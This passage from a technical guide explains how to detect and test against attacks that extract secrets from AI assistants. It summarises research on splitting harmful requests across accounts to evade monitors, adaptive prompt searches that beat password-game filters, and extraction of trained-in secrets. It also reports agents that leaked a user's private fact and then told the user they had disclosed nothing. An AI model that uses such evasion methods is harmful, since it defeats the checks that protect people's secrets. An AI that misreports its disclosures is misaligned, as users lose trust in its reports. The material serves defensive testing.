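A guard can look for series of questions that resemble an attack instead of calculating leakage. Researchers first developed such stateful detectors for image classifiers. To make a classifier mislabel a picture, an attacker who can see only its replies sends many slightly altered versions of the picture. Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner introduced a detector for such attacks in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). It stores a compressed form of each query and raises an alarm when a new one is too close to several earlier ones.

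The 2019 work included a countermeasure called query blinding, in which the attacker changes each picture so that the series looks ordinary but the replies still reveal what they want to know. *Blacklight* (2020) criticised the detector for clearing its memory after each alarm, which let a persistent attacker continue from other accounts. Blacklight uses hashing to compare queries faster. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), Blacklight reduced the success of the best attacks of its time to as low as 0%.

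That success didn't last. In the title of a 2023 paper, Ryan Feng and colleagues described stateful defences as "not yet secure against black-box attacks". *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) explains how newer attacks adjust the direction and size of each change so that no two queries are similar enough to cross the detector's threshold. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms, because legitimate queries are sometimes similar too. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) therefore adds a check for patterns in the classifier's results over time.

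Detectors for language models have to compare meanings, because the parts of a split question may have few words in common. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested a monitor that keeps each user's most suspicious messages, up to 30, and asks a model whether together they suggest misuse. A detector's score was the chance that it ranked a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless case, so guessing would score 0.5. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the score was 0.71 for single messages and 0.86 for users' histories.

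The team first tried a monitor that read only a user's latest messages, up to about 100, but attackers could push the revealing ones out of that range by sending enough harmless ones. Keeping the most suspicious messages made this harder, but mixing in harmless messages still caused many more false alarms for every detector the team tested. The monitor also works only if the provider can trace all of an attacker's messages to one user.

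*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to work without user identities by comparing each request with earlier ones from all users. One part is trained to group requests that serve the same harmful purpose even if their topics differ, and another checks that the first isn't merely grouping requests from people interested in the same subject. In the paper's tests, it detected more than 76% of harmful purposes and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. On a service with a million harmless requests a day, a rate of 0.2% would mean 2,000 false alarms daily. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) takes a similar approach, retrieving related queries from a shared collection before classifying a new one.

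### When accounts work together

TwinGate did much worse in a later study with the same lead author. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten policies, including one with no defence, on 91 harmful programming tasks that an attacker could split into permitted requests. They also collected 11,393 requests in which honest users wanted the same pieces of code. They set limits on how many legitimate requests a defence could block: 1% of these and 0.5% of unrelated requests. TwinGate blocked nothing at the threshold chosen in advance. The settings that blocked anything while staying within the 1% limit refused 43% to 63% of the unrelated requests. None of the other policies met both limits and reliably stopped the attacks.

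This is because the guard can't detect who combines the answers. If three accounts each ask for one piece of a harmful program, they may belong to one attacker or to three unrelated programmers. The requests look the same in both cases, so any rule based on them must treat both cases the same way. To stop a task, the guard has to block at least one necessary piece for everyone who asks for it. In a version of the test with one honest request for each of the 365 pieces, stopping all 91 tasks therefore meant blocking 91 honest requests, or 25%.

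Stable identities helped as long as attackers couldn't retry. When honest users came back under recognisable identities and attackers used new ones, blocking newcomers stopped every attack but also blocked about 0.8% of honest requests. Attackers succeeded 37% of the time when they had a second attempt at each piece of the secret, and 92% of the time when they had sixteen. Those who used a standard learning method to find out which wordings and identities got through succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for those who kept to one approach. The guard couldn't learn in the same way, because it never found out whether it had blocked an attacker or an honest user.

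Sun and colleagues used artificial tasks and created the honest requests themselves, so the percentages don't describe any real service. But the argument about who combines the answers doesn't depend on those choices. Sun and colleagues conclude that a defence needs either information from outside the requests, such as reliable identities, or a cost for opening new accounts and retrying.

A bank can protect a customer's code much more easily than a general assistant can withhold a subject, because every question about the code concerns the same secret. The bank can keep one list of candidates for that code and apply it to everyone who asks. A hundred colluding accounts then get no more answers than one, even if the bank doesn't know they are colluding. Honest users lose little, because hardly anyone except the owner has a reason to ask about that code. Likewise, the bank should audit the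 totals for a branch together, because otherwise two managers could each ask for one total and combine the answers.

Sharing the list causes more problems when many honest people ask about the same secret, as in a competition with hidden test labels. One contestant's questions can use up the answers that others need, and an attacker could use them up deliberately. The organisers can reserve some answers for each contestant, but must then plan for all contestants pooling what they learn.

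### What a shared history reveals about other people

Some filters combine the query histories of different users to catch attackers with many accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues found that these filters let one user discover what another has asked. For example, suppose an image service rejects any picture that closely resembles an earlier one. An attacker who suspects that someone has submitted a certain photograph can send a near-copy. If the service rejects the copy but accepts similar pictures that nobody has submitted before, the other person probably did send the photograph.

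A bank's filter can have the same effect. If it blocks a question about a company's accounts only after another customer has asked something similar, the refusal reveals that someone else is interested in the company. Rewording the refusal would make no difference, because whether the filter refuses depends on the other customer's question.

Simulatable auditing doesn't fully prevent this, because its guarantee applies to someone who already knows all the past replies. Suppose one person asks whether the code is below 200, and the guard answers. A second person, who knows the question but not the reply, asks whether the code ends in 0. If the first reply was "yes", 200 codes remain, and a "yes" now would leave 20, so a guard with a limit of 100 refuses. If the first reply was "no", 999,800 codes remain, and the guard answers. A refusal therefore shows the second person that the code is below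 200.

The guard can prevent this by ignoring its past replies and assuming that each one removed as many candidates as it could have. It would then refuse the second question in both cases. The guard would refuse even more questions this way, and its refusals would still show that somebody had asked about the code before. A separate history for each customer would hide that, but colluding accounts could then pool their answers again.

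### The log as a second secret

An audit log contains private information about customers, whose questions to a bank may mention debts, illnesses or divorces. It also contains information about the secret. If the log shows that only 122 codes are still possible, a thief who steals the log has a far better chance of guessing the code than the bank intended. The bank should therefore protect the log as carefully as the code, and the model shouldn't be able to read it.

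For the code, the bank does not need to store most of this. A program that audits fixed kinds of question needs only the list of remaining candidates, so it can discard the wording of each question and the asker's name. Detectors that compare meanings have to keep the messages, or at least compressed versions of them, because a message that looks harmless today may matter when a related question arrives next month.

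The bank must keep the history until the secret changes. If it deletes the log after 30 days while the code remains valid, the count restarts, and an attacker who has already asked thirteen halving questions can return to ask the last seven. A one-time code avoids this problem because the bank can delete the candidate list when the code expires after ten minutes.

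## Test the guard and judge the result

A bank that keeps the code out of the model, uses fixed replies and limits the number of guesses has a good design. A counter that restarts with each new session, or a detailed error message that nobody removed, can still undo it. Testing can find such mistakes, but before it starts, the bank should decide what counts as a leak and how long the attack will run. Otherwise testers can easily explain away a near miss or stop while the results look good.

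### Plant a secret and define a leak

The testers need invented customers and a full copy of the guard, including its filters, counters and logs. For each trial, they generate a new random code and store it where the real one would be.

With a made-up secret, a successful attack harms nobody, and testers can recognise a leak with certainty. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, searched 26,854 stored replies from models with planted secrets, using a detector that relied only on the secrets' format. It flagged 11,400 replies, but only 56% of those contained the right secret. The rest contained strings with the right format but the wrong value. A detector like this would probably do worse with six-digit codes, because they look like many other numbers.

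A leak can be the whole secret, part of it, an encoded form, or any information that helps an attacker guess it. Feng and Stiller counted only complete secrets. Their program removed everything except letters and digits from a reply and looked for the secret, then decoded any Base64 text once and looked again. This catches a secret with hyphens between its characters, but misses one written backwards or without its last character. A narrow rule is easy to apply consistently, but when it finds no leaks, there may still be leaks of the kinds it doesn't cover.

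The testers also set the number of queries, guesses and accounts, and decide what the attacker sees. The attacker should see everything a customer can observe, including delays and transfers to a human, and should know how the guard works. Some tests give the attacker more information. For example, Feng and Stiller's search program received, after each reply, the length of the stretch of the secret that the reply contained, which no outsider could know. Such help is useful for finding leaks, but it makes the number of queries a poor measure of how long a real attack would take.

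### Attack the limits and serve the customers

To test the guard against exhaustive guessing, testers can use up the permitted guesses with wrong codes and then submit the right one, rather than send a million codes. If the guard accepts the right code, the limit has failed. They should repeat the test with guesses split between the chat, the app and the telephone service, with many guesses sent at once, after requesting a new code, and after the owner logs in.

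Testers can also run the whole attack on a copy of the system that uses two-digit codes. With five guesses allowed, a blind attacker should find the code in about 50 of 1,000 trials, or 5%. If the attacker finds it in 80, either the replies leak information or the counter allows extra guesses.

To test the many-account attack, the testers spread guesses and questions over several accounts and pool the replies. The group should get no more guesses at a customer's code than a single account would. Two testers posing as branch managers can also each ask for one total and try to subtract one from the other.

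The testers must also measure how well the system serves honest users with the same version of the guard in place. The test requests should resemble real ones, including awkward ones from customers who have lost a code or want to discuss passwords.

Counting refusals by keyword is unreliable. Feng and Stiller's rule searched for words such as "cannot" and "sorry", and for one model it flagged all 64 replies to harmless questions about access rules and logging. The model may have refused every time, but the rule would also have flagged a helpful explanation of who cannot see a log. Someone therefore has to read at least a sample of the replies.

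### Secrets trained into a model

In their main experiments, Feng and Stiller trained open language models to know fictitious 16-character access codes and to refuse requests for them. Some versions learned to refuse more kinds of request than others. Each code had about 80 bits, too many to guess, so the attacker had to get it from the model.

The first experiment used an automated search that altered and recombined its most successful prompts. It covered 423 pairs of a secret and a model version:

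| Queries per secret | Average share of secrets not recovered |
|---|---|
| 16 | 82% |
| 32 | 76% |
| 64 | 70% |
| 128 | 61% |
| 256 | 51% |

Each doubling of the query budget recovered more secrets than the previous doubling had. A tester who stopped at 16 queries would have reported that most secrets were safe, and even at 256 queries the number recovered showed no sign of leveling off.

In the second experiment, Feng and Stiller built 4,096 prompts from four components with eight choices each. They ran every prompt for each of 48 pairs, using versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 8 and 32 billion parameters. At least one prompt extracted the secret in 30 of the pairs. As a check, they ran the same prompts on models that had never been trained on the secrets and found no leaks.

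Many leaks were rare. In 13 of the 30 leaking pairs, seven prompts or fewer caused a leak, and in four pairs only one did. A random sample of 256 prompts would, on average, have missed the leak in 41% of the leaking pairs.

| Leaking prompts among 4,096 | Random prompts needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3,892 |
| 7 | 1,426 |
| 20 | 569 |

The share of prompts that leak can therefore be a misleading score. In the larger model, the version with the broadest refusal training had 141 leaking prompts, 87% fewer than the 1,084 in the version with the narrowest training in this experiment, but all eight secrets leaked in both versions.

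A similar problem appeared when Feng and Stiller compared ways of choosing 256 of the 4,096 prompts. A method that favoured prompts similar to earlier successes typically found 28% of the leaking prompts, while one that only spread its choices evenly typically found 5%. But the first method had nothing to learn from until it found a leak, so it typically missed the leak entirely in 43% of the leaking pairs, the same share as the second. A builder should count the secrets an attacker gets, since one leak is enough to lose a secret.

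Running the prompts in batches of eight instead of singly changed the verdict for one pair from safe to leaking. Repeating the single runs in the same order reproduced every reply exactly. Small rounding differences are a plausible cause of the change. A bank should test the assistant in the same setup it will use in service.

The same pair also shows that a secret can seem safe in one test and leak in another. None of the 4,096 prompts extracted its secret when Feng and Stiller ran each one singly, but the automated search had recovered it with a prompt of its own. The opposite happened more often. Of 15 secrets that the search had failed to recover within 256 queries, ten leaked to at least one of the 4,096 prompts.

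The complete test covered only two sizes of one model family, with one random seed for training. The models always chose the most likely next token, which makes their replies repeatable but differs from how most assistants run. Feng and Stiller didn't check whether the models that never leaked had learned the secrets properly. The problem of rare leaks applies to the bank too, but the percentages don't, because the tested secrets were in the weights, where a bank wouldn't keep a customer's code.

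### What a clean result proves

Suppose a tester picks 256 of the 4,096 prompts at random and none leaks. Feng and Stiller calculate that, at 95% confidence, up to 46 of the 4,096 could still leak, because a random sample of 256 would miss all 46 about 5% of the time. If 46 do leak, an attacker trying the prompts in random order would need 87 attempts on average to find one.

When there is no fixed list of prompts, the formula for repeated attempts gives nearly the same answer. After n independent conversations without a leak, the leak rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 300 clean conversations still allow a leak rate of about 1%. If the model holds the code, the bank would need three million clean conversations to show that an attacker gains no more from a conversation than from a blind guess.

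Even then, the leak rate would be an average over the kinds of conversation in the test, while an attacker looks for the kind that leaks most. The rule also requires the testers to draw each conversation independently from the same pool. It doesn't apply to an adaptive attacker, who chooses each query based on earlier replies. A failed adaptive attack shows that this attacker failed within this budget, which is useful to know but doesn't give a percentage.

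A test can also miss a leak if it doesn't sample the model's answers at random. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan et al., 2025) tested models trained to forget certain information. Many seemed to have forgotten it when they always chose the most likely token, but the information came back with random sampling. In one example, a model that should have forgotten a new bus route's number gave an irrelevant answer when it chose the most likely tokens, but the most revealing of 64 sampled answers contained the number.

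Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore score a model by the most revealing of k replies to the same question. To estimate this, a tester collects n replies, where n is at least k, and counts the number c that leak. The chance that k replies include at least one leak is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If two of 200 replies leak, the rate per reply is 1%, but the estimated chance of a leak within 50 replies is 44%. The method also handles partial leaks: each reply gets a score from 0 to 1, and the result is the expected highest score among k replies.

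### Why nobody can prove safety by testing prompts

A known leak is easy to confirm by rerunning the prompt with the same random choices and checking the reply. Proving that no prompt leaks is much harder. A tester who can only send prompts has to try all of them, because any untested prompt could leak the secret. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible prompts of just 20 tokens.

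Feng and Stiller prove that even a tester with the model's full description has no efficient method for finding leaks or ruling them out that works for every model, assuming a widely held conjecture in computer science. Deciding whether any prompt leaks is NP-complete, which means that a proposed answer is quick to check but no fast method is known for finding one. Certifying that none leaks is coNP-complete, like checking whether published totals reveal a flag. Under a related conjecture, some safe models have no short proof of safety that someone else could check quickly.

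Randomness can make the task even harder. If the builder tolerates a small leak probability, they must prove that, for every prompt, few enough of the model's random choices lead to a leak. In general, this requires counting the choices that do.

These results concern the worst case, and some simple models are exceptions. Feng and Stiller give a fast method for models that process text in short stretches and combine the whole text only once, at the end. In their construction, a second combining step makes the problem hard again. Current language models combine information across the text in many layers, so this method is of little use to a bank.

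A trusted gate outside the model avoids the problem by checking every reply against the leak rule and replacing any that breaks it with a fixed safe reply. No reply that leaves the guard can break the rule, whatever the prompt, and nobody needs to analyse the model.

This guarantee covers only what the rule recognises, not what an attacker can infer from the gate's behaviour. A gate that compares replies with the true code satisfies Feng and Stiller's definition but still lets an attacker confirm guesses. The bank's code checker gives a stronger guarantee because it can produce only a few different transcripts, which limits what anyone can learn. The testers then only have to confirm that the bank built the checker as designed, which is much less work than testing every prompt.

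### Score a partial leak by the attacker's chances

The value of a partial leak depends on how much easier it makes the next guess. With five guesses allowed and a random six-digit code, the chances are:

| What the attacker learns | Candidates left | Chance within five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000,000 | 0.0005% |
| The first digit | 100,000 | 0.005% |
| The first two digits | 10,000 | 0.05% |
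| The first three digits | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| All six digits, if different, but not their order | 720 | 0.7% |

A bank that tolerates a risk of 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) could accept one leaked digit but not two. The last row is the worst leak in the table, but a score based on matching text could be close to zero for it because the digits may appear in the wrong places.

The testers also need a baseline, because some matches happen without a leak. *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels* (2026) describes a system in which one model role's reasoning was supposed to stay hidden from another. An initial measure, which counted shared four-word sequences, suggested a leakage rate of 84%. Most of the overlap occurred because both roles were solving the same problem and so used the same formulas and terms.

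*AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) used a better baseline to study agents that browse websites for a user. The user told the agent not to share personal details. The agent read a private fact on one site, such as the user's trade union membership. On another site, it then had to choose between options that matched particular facts and a general option that revealed nothing. Across six models, agents that held a secret revealed it by their choice in 61.1% of sessions.

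An agent might favour one option for unrelated reasons, so Shahriar and colleagues also ran agents that had not read any secret. If agents choose the union's option 80% of the time after reading about the membership and 20% of the time otherwise, the secret accounts for 60 percentage points. The agents' own reports could not replace this comparison, because in 34.5% of the sessions with a leak, the agent told the user that it had disclosed nothing.

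The bank can test the fraud flag similarly. The testers create pairs of accounts that differ only in the flag, hold the same conversations with both, and have a person or program guess which account is flagged. Blind guessing is right half the time. It would get 60 or more out of 100 right only about 3% of the time, so a score that high is good evidence of a leak. Smaller leaks take more guesses to detect. If the guesser is right 55% of the time, the testers need about 620 guesses for an 80% chance of detecting the leak. If the guesser is a trained program, the testers must score it on conversations that it didn't see in training. They should also look for rare replies that reveal the flag almost completely.

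A leak rate also needs a stated denominator. *CanaryBench* (2026), which tests summaries of groups of conversations, reports that 51 of 1,835 planted strings leaked, or 2.8%. It also defines a rate per group, which counts a group as leaking if its summary reveals even one string. If a summary reveals one of its group's 50 strings, the leak rate for that group is 2% counted by string and 100% counted by group.

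### Let the attacker adapt

Many tests send a fixed list of known attacks. This makes a defence look stronger than it is, because the builder may have designed it against those attacks, and the tester doesn't adapt them when a reply shows that an attempt almost worked.

In Feng and Stiller's experiments, three fixed prompts recovered an average of 8% of the secrets, while a search that started from the same three recovered 33% within 128 queries. Some of that gain comes from sending more queries, but a fixed list can't make use of extra queries.

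Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025), in *Foundation Model Self-Play*, automated attacks on a version of the password game Gandalf. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote small programs that sent a prompt to GPT-4o mini, which held the password, and extracted a guess from its reply. In most versions of the method, it saw how earlier programs had performed before it wrote the next one. In a comparison version, it saw an earlier program but no results. Each version produced 300 attack programs:

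| Level and defence | Success with feedback (strongest version) | Success without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1: none | 100% | 100% |
| 2: instruction to keep the password secret | 100% | 100% |
| 3: text filter on replies | 70% | 15% |
| 4: model checks replies | 70% | 15% |
| 5: word filter on incoming messages | 100% | 0% |
| 6: model checks incoming messages | 90% | 0% |
| 7: all four filters | 0% | 0% |

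The figures are medians of four runs. A builder who tested only with the attacks in the last column would have thought levels 5 and 6 were secure. Both models are now out of date, but this comparison depends more on the feedback than on the models.

The zeros for level 7 call for the same caution. The attacks that got past filters on messages rarely got past filters on replies, and no program managed both at once. This shows only what the method could do with 300 programs. Human players beat a combined defence in the version of the game that Pfister and colleagues ran.

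Dharna and colleagues also had the model write new defences, which had to answer harmless questions to qualify. Within ten rounds, the model produced defences that stopped all 18 attack programs chosen for the test. The researchers suggest that defending is easier than attacking in this game, and that an automated process would probably fix weaknesses as soon as it found them. The experiment is weak evidence for this because the 18 programs were fixed. The attackers had succeeded earlier by studying the defences and trying again, but they had no chance to do that with the new ones.

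After each repair, a builder should let the attackers start again with a full budget. Using more than one kind of attacker also helps. In Feng and Stiller's tests on a compressed version of the smaller Qwen3, a language model that proposed prompts recovered none of the secrets in 128 queries, while their search by recombination recovered 14%.

### A test record for the six-digit code

A short record keeps the claims tied to what the testers did. The figures below are invented. The first part is fixed before the test:

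| Setting | Entry |
|---|---|
| Guard | Full copy of the bank's system; a separate program holds the code and the model never receives it |
| Secret | A new random six-digit code for each trial |
| Leak | The guard accepts a code after five failures, or its replies raise the chance of guessing the code within five attempts above 1 in 10,000 |
| Attacker's view | The text and timing of every reply, the full design, and 2,000 accounts |

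The testers fill in the results afterwards:

| Test and budget | Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Guess limit: 1,000 trials with five wrong guesses spread over accounts and services, then the right code | The guard rejected the right code every time | The limit fails in less than 0.3% of such trials (95% confidence). While it holds, blind guessing succeeds at most five times in a million |
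| Checker's replies: 10,000 wrong guesses, half with a correct first digit; a trained program tries to tell which | 50.3% correct | This program is right less than 51.2% of the time (95% confidence) |
| Data sent to the model: logs of 3,000 conversations | The planted code never appeared | The separation worked in these conversations |
| Adaptive attack: two automated attackers and five people, in the same 3,000 conversations | Nobody recovered a code | These attackers failed within this budget; no general leak rate follows |
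| Honest customers: 1,000 realistic requests | Four wrongful refusals | The guard wrongly refuses fewer than 1% of similar requests (95% confidence) |

The record applies only to the version the bank tested, so a new model, filter or login route requires a new test. For the fraud flag, the bank would use the paired accounts instead of the guess-limit test, and report both the guesser's success rate and the most revealing reply.
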